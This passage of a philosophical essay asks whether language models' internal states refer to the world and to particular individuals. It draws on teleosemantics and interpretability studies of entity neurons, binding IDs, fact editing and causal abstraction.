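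Teleosemantics explains error by appealing to functions. On this account, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait has persisted. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since animals still have hearts because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive.

The same reasoning applies to the cells that make a frog strike at passing flies. These cells persisted because they carried information about flies, which helped frogs eat more and leave more offspring. If the cells respond to a passing pellet, they fail to do what evolution selected them for, so the frog's state is wrong even though the pellet caused it. Learning can select states too, by strengthening those that lead to success.

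Coelho Mollo and Millière derive two conditions for referential grounding from such theories:

- *Information.* The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain.
- *Selection.* Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that has become a standard objection to teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of a living person. This "Swampman" could walk home and greet the person's friends, but its states have no history of selection, so teleosemantics implies that it isn't thinking about the friends or anything else. According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it once Swampman starts learning from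 its successes and failures.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that if a language model got the weights of a fully trained one by chance, like the mug classifier with weights from a random number generator, its states would represent nothing. No history would determine which of its outputs count as successes. Even a short period of further training would begin to change this. A trained model copied to another computer is different, because training explains why the copy has its weights.

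In a variant of the case, a model goes through only the first stage of training but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that went through every stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this model has only the grounding that the first stage provides. On their view, as on Burge's, networks that perform identical computations can differ in what their states represent. This is a drawback of the theory, because a researcher could discover the difference only from the training records.

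### Predicting the next word

A text-only language model is connected to dogs and cities only through the people who wrote its training text, but what they wrote depends partly on what dogs and cities are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this indirect link satisfies the information condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model depends on people for all its links to the world, which makes it substantially different from an animal.

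The selection condition is harder to meet. In the first stage, *pre-training*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training penalty is

$$-\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. (Models really predict words and parts of words.) With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 if $p = 0.5$ and about 0.11 if $p = 0.9$. This penalty depends only on words, so it might seem that training can select states only for carrying information about words.

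Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system can do one thing by doing another. Predicting the next word is the model's *proximate* function, but some of its states may also have an *ultimate* function that involves the world. They point out that people can describe one situation in a vast number of ways, so tracking the situation takes far less capacity than memorising all the descriptions. Training therefore tends to favour states that track the situation.

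Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found directions in its activation space that encode whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move, or belongs to the opponent. When they edited the activations to switch a square from the opponent to the player about to move, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered position.

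This is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses information about the position. It's less clear that training selected the states for tracking a position on a board rather than a complicated pattern in the written moves. The moves so far determine the position, so no training example could have rewarded tracking one without rewarding tracking the other. If two pairs of players make the same moves in different cities, the network enters the same state for both games. The state may represent a position, but training didn't give it the function of tracking one game in particular.

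Coelho Mollo and Millière make the argument from pre-training only tentatively. They think it works best in restricted domains like board games, because ordinary text follows few strict rules. They also suggest that something like selection may happen while a model processes a single prompt. For example, a user might give it several colour names with their numerical values and ask for the next value, and the model might then favour activations that fit the task. But such activations don't persist after the run, so this is a weak case of selection.

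### Feedback from people

Developers usually continue training a chatbot after pre-training. In *preference tuning*, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses the penalty

$$-\log \frac{r_w^{\beta}}{r_w^{\beta} + r_l^{\beta}},$$

where $r_w$ is the factor by which tuning has multiplied the probability of the preferred answer, $r_l$ is the same factor for the rejected answer, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Before tuning both factors are 1, so the penalty is about 0.69. If $\beta = 1$ and tuning doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the penalty falls to about 0.22.

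Suppose that raters, the people who compare the answers, always choose the more accurate one. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, fine-tuning then selects internal states because they carry information that helps the model give true answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so these states acquire a function that involves the world. The model can still make mistakes, since a state can have a function without always performing it. Raters may also prefer helpful or harmless answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think these standards involve the world too. They regard fine-tuning as the most straightforward way for a language model to meet the selection condition.

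Grindrod finds it odd that a stage of training as marginal as tuning could determine whether a model has content, when pre-training produces most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is separate from being impressive, since simple animals have states with content and a system without any could still produce impressive outputs. This seems right, but tuning would also have to act on the states that carry the information. If it mostly changed the model's tone, for example, it would give few new functions to the states that pre-training had produced.

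The formula also shows that the world affects this training only indirectly. It contains probabilities and a record of which answer a rater preferred, but no term for whether the answer was true. If every rater wrongly believes that a certain bridge opened in 1890, tuning will reward the wrong date. But when a rater has checked the date on the bridge itself, the actual opening date helps explain the reward.

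### Results that a machine can check

Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the result. Coelho Mollo and Millière's arguments concern prediction and fine-tuning towards norms such as accuracy, so applying them to these tasks is an inference from their account. Such training could select for different things depending on what the check measures.

Success in arithmetic depends on neither anyone's opinion nor a physical object. When a model writes a computer program, its success depends on whether the program works on a real machine, so training can select states for carrying information about what programs do. A quiz with an answer key is closer to human feedback, because a person wrote the key. If a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature and a thermometer reading determines its score, its success depends on the weather.

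Robots offer an even more direct connection. Some recent models learn from combinations of images, instructions, bodily states and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training selects at least some internal states because they help the robot bring about a certain result. But attaching a language model to a robot isn't enough. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps that a robot can carry out, but the robot's successes and failures don't change the language model, so the robot adds nothing to what the model's states represent.

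Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. For example, CLIP, an older model, learned to match photographs with captions, but they doubt that this gave its internal states any function beyond the matching.

### Cojocariu's objection

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that a language model's connection to the world is only derived from that of the people who rate its answers. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article responds to a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper.) A frog has internal states that represent flies, and the frog itself goes hungry if it misses too many of them. A language model succeeds when it produces text that raters approve of. The raters know about the world and apply standards of accuracy, but the model receives only a number that reflects their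 judgement of a piece of text.

Cojocariu also distinguishes causal coupling from causal ancestry. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, since they stop responding if you remove it. Fires are only part of a language model's causal ancestry. They are among the remote causes of its weights, but putting out a fire changes nothing in the model. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers would gradually change how they use words like "heavy" and "outside" as they lived there, but the model would keep producing advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trained it on new text.

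Coelho Mollo and Millière do not appear to have published a reply, but their paper responds to part of the objection. They accept that the model's connection to the world depends on people, but argue that the question is whether its states have meaning independently of an interpreter, not whether the model acquired that meaning without help. A person who learns about uranium from a book also depends on other people, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

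One can also answer the point about raters with the example of a dog that learns to find truffles. The handler decides when the dog has succeeded and gives it a treat. The treat carries no more information about truffles than a rater's score does about bridges. Yet it is natural to say that the dog's state represents truffles, because the dog got the treat when there was a truffle in the ground. Similarly, natural selection depends only on how many offspring a frog leaves, and flies matter because they help to explain that number.

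However, the dog can smell the truffle, so the example doesn't answer the objection about causal coupling. The main disagreement is whether content requires such coupling. The strong causal condition on reference requires contact through a sensor, which is similar to Cojocariu's requirement. The weak condition allows the causal link to run through other people. The example of the person who reads about uranium doesn't settle the disagreement, because that person has perceived many other things and a text-only model has perceived nothing.

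The Mars example seems less persuasive. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, but that map is still about Earth. If the model gives settlers bad advice because its states concern conditions on Earth, then those states have content, but the wrong content for Mars. Cojocariu denies that they have content for a deeper reason. He thinks grounding begins with an organism's own experience of things that matter to it, and that no amount of training on text can replace that experience. Someone who thinks states can represent without experience will reject this starting point.

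### Content without human psychology

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend an approach that makes it easier to drop requirements based on organisms. As externalists, they explain content by relations to things outside the system, but they think existing externalist theories are anthropocentric because those theories describe how the relations work in humans. Kripke, for example, describes people who name something and others who intend to use the name in the same way. Cappelen and Dever propose to find the more general pattern behind such descriptions, then look for it in AI systems.

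Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program, SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank rejects her mortgage application. Lucie wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Looking inside the network doesn't help, since the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films. But SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. Their explanation starts from this history, which plays a similar role to the original naming in Kripke's account.

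They also need a principle for choosing among theories, since different theories could be generalised in different ways. They suggest, roughly, that the right theory is one that maximises the knowledge of those who interpret the system. This gives interpreters a role that Coelho Mollo and Millière's account avoids. And if critics like Cojocariu are right, a feature that looks peculiar to humans may be essential to having content. Dropping a theory's requirement for an intention or a sense organ would need a justification other than the wish to include AI systems.

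Cappelen and Dever discuss separately whether SmartCredit uses names, and consider using mental files to answer the question. Lucie's score shows why general content and reference need different explanations. The training history may explain why "550" means poor creditworthiness, but Lucie need not have been in the training data. If another applicant had the same data, the network would compute the same score in the same way. This score is Lucie's because the input data came from her and the bank attached the result to her application.

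### Selection for a kind and selection for an individual

Coelho Mollo and Millière use Paris and uranium as examples of what a representation can be about. Paris is a particular and uranium is a kind, and selection works differently for the two. Many flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, and each fly could be eaten only once. No single fly explains why frogs still have the cells, so the cells' function concerns flies in general. When the cells respond today, the fly in front of the frog is the token-level cause. In Burge's terms, selection could at most supply an attributive here, and the fly would be the particular that an application refers to.

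A state could have the function of tracking one individual if that individual had the role in its history that flies in general have in the frog's. Applying teleosemantics in this way goes beyond what Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, but it seems to require that:

1. the individual helped to cause many of the training examples that shaped the state;
2. the training also included similar individuals, and confusing them with this one led to worse results;
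3. the state persisted because it carried information that kept this individual apart from the others.

Training could well select an internal state because it carries information about one particular city, such as Paris, France. Many people have written about Paris, and much of what they wrote depends on what the city is like. The training text also mentions Lyon, Rome and the town of Paris in Texas. If a story's characters leave Paris and drive to Dallas for lunch, a model that confuses the two places called Paris will predict the rest of the story badly. Raters who check an answer about the French city's museums penalise the same confusion.

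This history also handles duplicates better than a description does. An exact copy of Paris in a distant galaxy wouldn't have caused any of the training text, so it wouldn't help explain why the state persisted.

It remains unclear whether the state's function is to track Paris or only to track how people write about Paris. The city affects the results of pre-training only through text, so a new museum that nobody writes about makes no difference. Othello-GPT raises a similar problem. Feedback from a rater who has looked at the museum would help to separate the two possibilities, but a rater who relies on a guidebook only adds more text.

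Suppose the training text mentions Marta Ellingham, a village librarian, only once, in a local newspaper report that she won a prize for her tulips. A causal chain leads from her through the reporter to the model's weights, so she may satisfy the information condition. But no other training example required the model to distinguish her from anyone else. If the article were repeated in the training text, the model might learn to reproduce the sentence about her, but it could learn a sentence about an invented librarian in the same way. Training therefore gave no state the function of tracking Marta. When her name appears in a prompt, the model may enter states with only general content, such as those that track librarians or prize-winners.

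Being mentioned often doesn't guarantee such a function either. Suppose a dentist and a painter are both called John Miller, and the training text mentions each hundreds of times but rarely gives enough context to tell them apart. The model might develop one state for both men. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about the determinacy of content misguided, because they treat theories of content as scientific explanations. Their view is reasonable for the frog, since we can predict when it will strike without deciding whether its state represents flies or small dark things. It's less satisfactory for John Miller, because if the state represents him as a dentist, we can't say whether it is correct without knowing which man it is about.

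A state might also track an individual who had no part in its selection. A newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. Evolution selected a mechanism that makes the chick imprint on whichever hen is its mother. The state this mechanism produces can then have the function of tracking that particular hen, even though evolution didn't select any state for tracking her.

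Training may have produced a comparable mechanism in language models, because predicting a story usually requires distinguishing its characters. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour Marta runs the village library, and she has lost her keys." The mechanism might produce a state whose function is to track whoever the user is writing about. Marta would be causally connected to this state through the user, who knows her, so it wouldn't matter that the training text contained almost nothing about her.

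But the user might have made Marta up. The model would then receive the same text and enter the same state, as the classifier did with the two mugs, but there would be no one for the state to be about. Pre-training rewards tracking a character in a novel as much as tracking a person in a newspaper. The mechanism's function may therefore be only to track *discourse referents*, the individuals that a text introduces, whether or not they exist. Raters could reward a model for treating fictional people as fictional, but this would teach it a general difference between fiction and fact. Only the user's acquaintance with Marta could make the state about her.

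## Internal representations of individuals in language models

Language models get most facts about famous people and places right, so their internal states must distinguish Barack Obama from Donald Trump. But a state can distinguish them without being about either man in particular. The descriptions "the 44th president" and "the 45th president" also distinguish them, and each would have described somebody else if an election had gone differently.

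A model's state for an individual could work in at least two ways. It might include a *singular element*, whose function is to stand for one individual regardless of its attributes, as "that" does in Burge's "that F". Or it might be only a *bundle* of attributives, such as "iron", "tower" and "in Paris", which represents whatever fits them. Either kind of state could distinguish the Eiffel Tower from other towers, so we need unusual cases to tell which kind a model has. Burge made no predictions about networks, and the predictions in the table are inferences from his distinction.

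| Case | The state has a singular element | The state is only a bundle |
|---|---|---|
| One individual under two names | Both names can lead to one element, even if texts describe the individual differently under each | The states match only as far as the descriptions match |
| Two individuals with one name | Two elements, once the context shows who is meant | Two bundles, as far as the descriptions differ |
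| Two individuals with the same description | Two elements | One bundle |
| One individual about whom most of the training text is false | The state is about that individual and misdescribes them | The state is about whoever fits, or about nobody |

### Neurons for named individuals

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported an entity feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, by the physicist Joo Yull Rhee, amplifying this feature steered the model towards writing about the bridge. Rhee points out that the model receives the name in several pieces, yet the feature responds to the whole name and not just to "golden" or "bridge". But amplifying a bundle of properties such as "orange suspension bridge in San Francisco" could have steered the model in the same way.

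More recently, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues searched seven models for single neurons they call entity cells. The name alludes to an old hypothesis in neuroscience that a person might have a brain cell that responds only to their grandmother.

They took 200 popular entities and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last piece of the name, they recorded how far each neuron's activation was above or below its usual level, measured in standard deviations. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they then gave each neuron the score

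$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation across prompts}}.$$

A neuron with the values 6, 7 and 8 on three prompts about an entity scores about 60. One with the values 0, 7 and 14 has the same mean but scores only about 9, because it responds less consistently. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate cell for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

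To test whether the model used the candidate neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number. When they did this to the Obama neuron, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 passed a check of this kind.

They also tried to activate an entity's neuron without naming the entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the state at X to an average over many entities, and then switched on the neuron for an entity such as Obama. Across 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next words 63.3% of the time. Switching on another entity's neuron worked only 1.8% of the time. The 63.3% may be somewhat too high, because they chose the best strength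 for each entity separately. The evidence from the other model families was weaker.

Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and translations of "Paris" led to another. These neurons therefore respond to more than one string of letters, and Yona and colleagues suggest that they encode an entity's identity.

The list of neurons gives some reasons to doubt that they represent particular individuals. Helen of Troy and the city of Troy have the same top neuron, probably because the researchers took their measurements at the end of each name, and both names end in "Troy". "Paul", "Peter" and "David" each have a neuron that passed the check, although many people have these names. The Norse god Thor has one too, so passing the check doesn't show that a name refers to a real individual.

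An entity cell could also work like a library's catalogue number, which leads to a record describing a book without describing the book itself. This would fit Yona and colleagues' view that the cells give access to information spread across later parts of the network. The cell would then be a good candidate for a singular element. But if the cell only retrieves the record, and the record only describes someone, the two together may still be a bundle.

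*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that a model's information about an entity's language, country, continent and time zone often overlaps in one internal state, which makes it hard to change one without affecting the others. This is consistent with the bundle hypothesis, since the properties in a bundle can overlap.

### Names that a model recognises

Some directions in a model's activations respond to whether the model has information about an individual, not to who the individual is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such directions with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break an activation pattern into a few active components from a much larger set.

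"Do I Know This Entity?" (Ferrando et al., 2024) tested the model Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Each component's score for a type of entity was how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. The paper selected the component whose lowest score across the four types was highest. For example, a component that scored 0.8 for players and 0.6 for each of the other types would beat one that scored 0.9 for players and 0.2 for songs.

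Strengthening the component for unknown entities made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline to answer almost every question in a test. Strengthening the component for known entities could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. So the model uses information about whether an entity is known when it answers.

The component for known entities is active for both LeBron James and the song "Yellow Submarine", so it can't single out either. Its content is general, perhaps "familiar". It doesn't indicate that something exists. When Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the component for unknown entities was active more often, although all the songs were real.

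### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Researchers can also change a fact that a model has stored. Yona and colleagues tried this on Obama's marriage. They looked for a vector $\delta$ that, when added to the model's state at Obama's name, would make it name a different spouse. Their procedure adjusted $\delta$ to reduce

$$\lambda_a L_a + \lambda_p L_p + \lambda_2 \lVert\delta\rVert,$$

where $L_a$ is high if the new spouse's name is unlikely, $L_p$ is high if six other facts become unlikely, such as his birth in Hawaii, and the last term keeps the change small. The $\lambda$s determine how much each goal counts. This was a single case, and it left the model's weights alone. Other methods, such as one called ROME, change the weights, so the edit lasts.

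If an engineer edits a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, people usually describe the result as a model with false information about the Eiffel Tower. This description assumes that the model's state for the tower is still about the one in Paris. Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt supports this description. The edit changes what the model outputs about the tower, but the name still came from people who used it for the one in Paris.

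The bundle hypothesis predicts the same answer if most of the bundle still fits. The description "the wrought-iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built in 1889" still picks out the tower in Paris, even if one item in it is wrong. So we can't determine from a single edit which hypothesis is right.

But suppose the engineer makes fifty edits, until the model describes the Eiffel Tower as a medieval brick tower in Rome that leans slightly. The stored description now fits the Torre delle Milizie, a real tower in Rome. The bundle hypothesis implies that the state now represents that tower. If the state instead has a singular element that keeps its original referent, it still represents the Eiffel Tower but misdescribes it in fifty ways.

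The second answer seems better, at least immediately after the edits. Yetman points out that someone who aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map of Toronto. Similarly, a state can reliably produce false answers and still be about the tower.

The state's referent might change later. Suppose developers trained the edited model on thousands of texts about the Torre delle Milizie, a tower in Rome, and this training used and reshaped the same state. The state would then persist increasingly because of the Roman tower. The name "Madagascar" changed its referent in a similar way. The fifty edits alone don't give the state such a history.

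The edits may also change less than they seem to. An editing procedure that rewards the word "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" may only connect a name with a word. To show that the model now represents the tower as being in Rome, researchers would have to test less direct consequences, such as whether the model recommends a train to Rome to someone who wants to climb the tower.

### How a model keeps Alice and Bob apart

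A language model's weights can't contain facts about people a user has just made up. If a story says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model may already have information about both countries, but it has to use the prompt to connect each person with the right country. Researchers call this *binding*.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with *binding IDs*. For Alice and Bob, the process is:

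1. The model gives Alice and France one ID, which we can write as 0, and gives Bob and Thailand another, 1.
2. It adds a vector for the ID to its vector for each word. Bob's state becomes $f(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1)$, where $f(\text{Bob})$ carries information about the name and $b_E(1)$ is the ID vector for a person. Thailand's state becomes $f(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)$, where $b_A(1)$ is the matching ID vector for a country.
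3. When a question asks where Bob lives, the model finds the country whose ID matches Bob's.
4. That country is Thailand, so it outputs "Bangkok".

If this is right, exchanging the IDs of the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the two ID vectors, added it to France's state and subtracted it from Thailand's. In a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, accuracy judged against the original story fell from 99% to 0% for the person mentioned first and from 100% to 3% for the other. When they exchanged the people's IDs as well, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors instead made almost no difference.

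The ID vector is a promising candidate for a singular element because it doesn't describe Bob. The same vector can mark a different person in another story, much as the word "that" can refer to different things on different occasions. Feng and Steinhardt also found that ID vectors from one kind of task worked in others. In Burge's terms, $f(\text{Bob})$ would be the general part and the occurrence of the ID vector $b_E(1)$ would be the application, though this is an inference and not Burge's view.

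Longer stories need more than this mechanism. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three ways in which a model might find the right answer. Suppose a story says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In another story, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the state just before the model's answer from the Ann run into the Tim run. The new answer depends on what the copied state carries:

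- If it carries a *position*, "the second pair", the answer in Tim's story becomes "jam".
- If it carries the *word* in the question, "Ann", the answer becomes "ale".
- If it carries a *pointer* to the answer itself, "pie", the answer becomes "pie".

Across nine models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of all three. With twenty pairs in the story, position mattered most for pairs near the beginning and end. For pairs in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the behaviour of one Gemma model. A simple model that combined the three mechanisms agreed closely with the networks' predictions, at 95% on their measure. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also separates an order-based mechanism from one based on the words themselves, and intervenes on the part of the attention computation associated with each. (*Attention* is how a model moves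 information from earlier words to later ones.)

This makes it less certain that the ID is a pure singular element. If it means "the second person in the text", it has descriptive content, although it describes Bob's place in the text and not Bob himself. But Feng and Steinhardt found that the answers barely changed when they altered the model's information about where the names appeared in the prompt. The order of mention may determine which ID someone gets without being what the ID represents. Similarly, your place in a queue determines the number on your ticket, but the number still stands for you if you go and sit somewhere else.

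### Individuals that exist only in the text

A model needs more structure to keep track of several facts about each individual. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which, for instance, a table was made in one country and a brush designed in another. They could easily read two numbers from the states in a model's middle layers, one for the entity and one for the relation. When they plotted the states by these two numbers, the states formed a rough grid. The state for Australia might be in the cell for entity 1 and relation 1, and the state for France in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2. When they moved a state from one cell to another, the model's answers changed accordingly.

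Dai and colleagues compare this grid with Discourse Representation Theory, a theory of meaning in linguistics. It would represent such a text roughly as

$$[\,x, y:\ \text{table}(x),\ \text{brush}(y),\ \text{made in}(x, \text{Australia}),\ \text{designed in}(y, \text{France})\,].$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are discourse referents, which allow later sentences to add information about the same table without describing it again. But this representation is true if there is any table made in Australia and any brush designed in France, so it has only existential content, even though it contains a separate symbol for each individual. For $x$ to be about one particular table, something outside the representation has to connect $x$ to that table.

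The experiment with Alice and Bob also shows, more directly, that a binding ID can work without a real referent. The researchers made up the stories, so there was no Alice or Bob for the model's states to be about, but the model still answered nearly every question correctly. If a user types the same words about two real neighbours, any reference to them depends on the user, as it did for Marta the librarian.

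Models also have to keep track of discourse referents as they change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines what happens inside a model when a single swap changes what some boxes contain. The test is quite artificial, since the boxes are named with letters and each object's name is a single word or part of a word. We do not yet know whether models use the same mechanism in ordinary stories, where people move around and change jobs.

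A model can also lose track of which attribute belongs to which individual. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a preprint from a small company, tested how many pairs models could recall at once. With only four pairs, recall in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had fallen more than halfway towards chance. Qwen2.5-3B, a newer and smaller model, did much better and reached the test's limit of 24 pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that successful recall doesn't show that a model maintains a representation of the world. When recall fails, a model may assign Bob's city to Alice, and it may then be unclear which discourse referent its state is about.

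### Four tests

Researchers have run the tests with two names for one individual and with one name shared by two individuals. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) collected five models' internal states for mentions of thousands of entities in real sentences. If a model distinguishes individuals, its states should be similar only for mentions of the same individual. Their score, which has a maximum of 1, combines two proportions that resemble precision and recall. It is high when an individual's states lie close together with few states for other individuals among them.

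**One individual under two names.** The models' scores, roughly averaged over easy and hard cases, ranged from 0.66 to 0.8. They did worse when the names looked very different. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on cases like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also played as "Taugrés". In a small experiment, the model also answered less consistently about an organisation when its names were very different. On average, its most common answer made up 39% of its answers about such an organisation, compared with 71% when the names were similar.

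A model could score low on this test even if its states do refer. You might know a team as Taugrés from an old newspaper and as Saski Baskonia from television without realising that they are the same team. You would have two mental files, both about that team. The test measures whether a model connects two names, not whether either name leads to a state about an individual.

**Two individuals with one name.** The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9. In Llama-2 7B, the states for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start of the network but clearly separate by layer 8. In Yona and colleagues' Qwen model, the neuron for "Georgia" is in layer 1, where the network has had little opportunity to use the context. If Qwen resembles Llama in this respect, that neuron may respond to the shared name rather than to either place.

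Sakata and colleagues first used the correct labels to find directions that separate the entities, then reduced each state to 20 numbers along those directions. This could make any set of states look better organised, but older word vectors that ignore context scored much lower after the same treatment, so the labels alone don't explain the result. The model also seems able to use the information. When the researchers inserted a state for San Diego or San Francisco into a question about which city it stood for, Llama-2 13B answered correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

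These results fit both hypotheses, because the two Georgias differ in almost every property. A bundle of properties that includes "Tbilisi" and "Caucasus" is easy to distinguish from one that includes "Atlanta" and "peaches".

A test with two individuals who share a description would be more informative, but Sakata and colleagues didn't include one. The binding experiments don't settle the question either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, gave every individual in a story a different name and a different favourite food. A suitable prompt might say that two plumbers called David are waiting outside, and then that one David leaves while the other rings the bell. If the model has only bundles of properties, it should tend to merge the two men until the text gives them different properties, whereas a model with singular elements could keep two IDs from the start.

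Even success would not settle which ID belongs to which man, because nothing in the text determines this before either man does anything. The model could have two discourse referents without either one being about the David on the left.

The same problem is worse for information in the weights. If the training text contained exactly the same sentences about two real Davids, the model would presumably develop one state for both, as it might for the two John Millers. That state might still refer to one of the men if he alone was the source of the text that shaped it. If both men were sources, there may be no fact about which one it represents.

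Most of the text about an individual may be false, as in Kripke's example of Jonah. A model's output can't show whether its state is about the historical prophet or about nobody, but a controlled experiment could at least distinguish two ways of handling a correction. Researchers could train a model on a small set of texts in which nearly everything said about a woman called Ruth Calder is actually true of her deputy, then tell the model in a prompt that Ruth did none of these things. If the model has a singular element for Ruth, it should be able to keep that element and remove the false properties. If it has only a bundle of properties, removing most of them should leave little to connect later sentences about Ruth with the earlier ones.

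Yona and colleagues' edit to Obama's marriage only loosely resembles this test, because they changed one property and deliberately kept six others fixed.

### Reference as a profile of uses

Rhee describes reference as a *profile*, a structured set of abilities to use an expression, draw inferences, distinguish similar cases and accept corrections. He thinks that asking whether a state is connected to an object oversimplifies reference. Your profile for "Paris" might include knowing about its museums, remembering a childhood holiday there and knowing that it isn't the town in Texas. Another person's profile might be quite different, but you can both still talk about the same city because your uses overlap and you can correct each other.

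According to Rhee, a language model has none of the perceptions or memories behind a human profile. Training can still turn the traces that people's profiles leave in text into numerical relations. He illustrates how the model uses these relations with the score that it gives each possible next word $v$,

$$z_v = h \cdot e_v + b_v,$$

where $h$ is the model's current state, $e_v$ is a learned vector for the word and $b_v$ is a constant. After "Paris is the capital of", the state aligns with the vector for "France", so "France" gets a high score. After a sentence about Paris, Texas, the state is different and favours other words. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, which they inherit from people and which consists in selecting the right profile in context.

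This account plausibly explains how a model can use one name in several ways. It also explains why the Golden Gate Bridge feature affects so many different sentences, but it is less successful at explaining which individual a profile is about.

Suppose every sentence about one individual has a counterpart about another that puts the model in the same state $h$. Since $e_v$ and $b_v$ are fixed after training, every word then gets the same score in both cases, so the model has no ability that applies to only one of the two individuals. This would be true of Paris and an exact copy of it in a distant galaxy, or of two librarians about whom newspapers happened to print the same sentences.

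Rhee could reply that profiles include corrections. When someone confuses the twins Judy and Trudy, other people soon correct the mistake, and a model trained on their conversations might learn to distinguish the twins. This helps with real twins, whose friends can tell them apart, but not with the copy of Paris, because the people who live there make the same corrections in the same words.

A better reply for him would be that only our Paris helped to shape the training text. He can say this because he accepts the causal accounts of reference and wants to extend them. But then the causal history determines which city the profile is about, and the profile explains what the model can do with a reference it already has.

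There are also profiles of things that don't exist, such as Thor. In the stories he has a hammer and a father called Odin, and a claim about him can get those stories wrong. A model could distinguish him from Loki and accept corrections about him as well as it does for Obama. Rhee allows profiles to concern a "domain" as well as an individual, so he could say that Thor's profile concerns Norse mythology. But then having a profile isn't enough to show that a state refers to a particular thing.

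### What intervening on a state can show

Rhee is right that experiments such as amplifying the bridge feature are important because they show that the model uses the feature, so researchers haven't merely attached a label to a correlation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state more exactly what such experiments can establish. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ a simpler model of what it computes, such as the story about binding IDs. Let $\tau$ translate the network's states into states of $H$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on $H$. The simpler model describes the network correctly if

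$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers. So if you exchange two states in the network and translate the result, you should get what $H$ gives when you exchange the corresponding IDs in it.

This equation doesn't restrict which particulars the states of $H$ stand for. Suppose one variable in $H$ can have the value "Obama" or "Trump". We can replace "Obama" everywhere with "Obama's duplicate in a distant galaxy" and adjust $\tau$ and $\omega$ to match. The equation still holds, since relabelling doesn't affect what causes what in $H$. So no such experiment, however precise, could show that the value stands for Obama rather than his duplicate. This is Putnam's permutation argument again, applied to experiments instead of true sentences.

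Geiger and colleagues say that we often want a state's content to depend on its causes as well as its effects. Intervening on activations reveals effects well, but it replaces the usual causes with the researcher's action. For example, when Yona and colleagues switched on the Obama neuron at "X", the question had not mentioned Obama.

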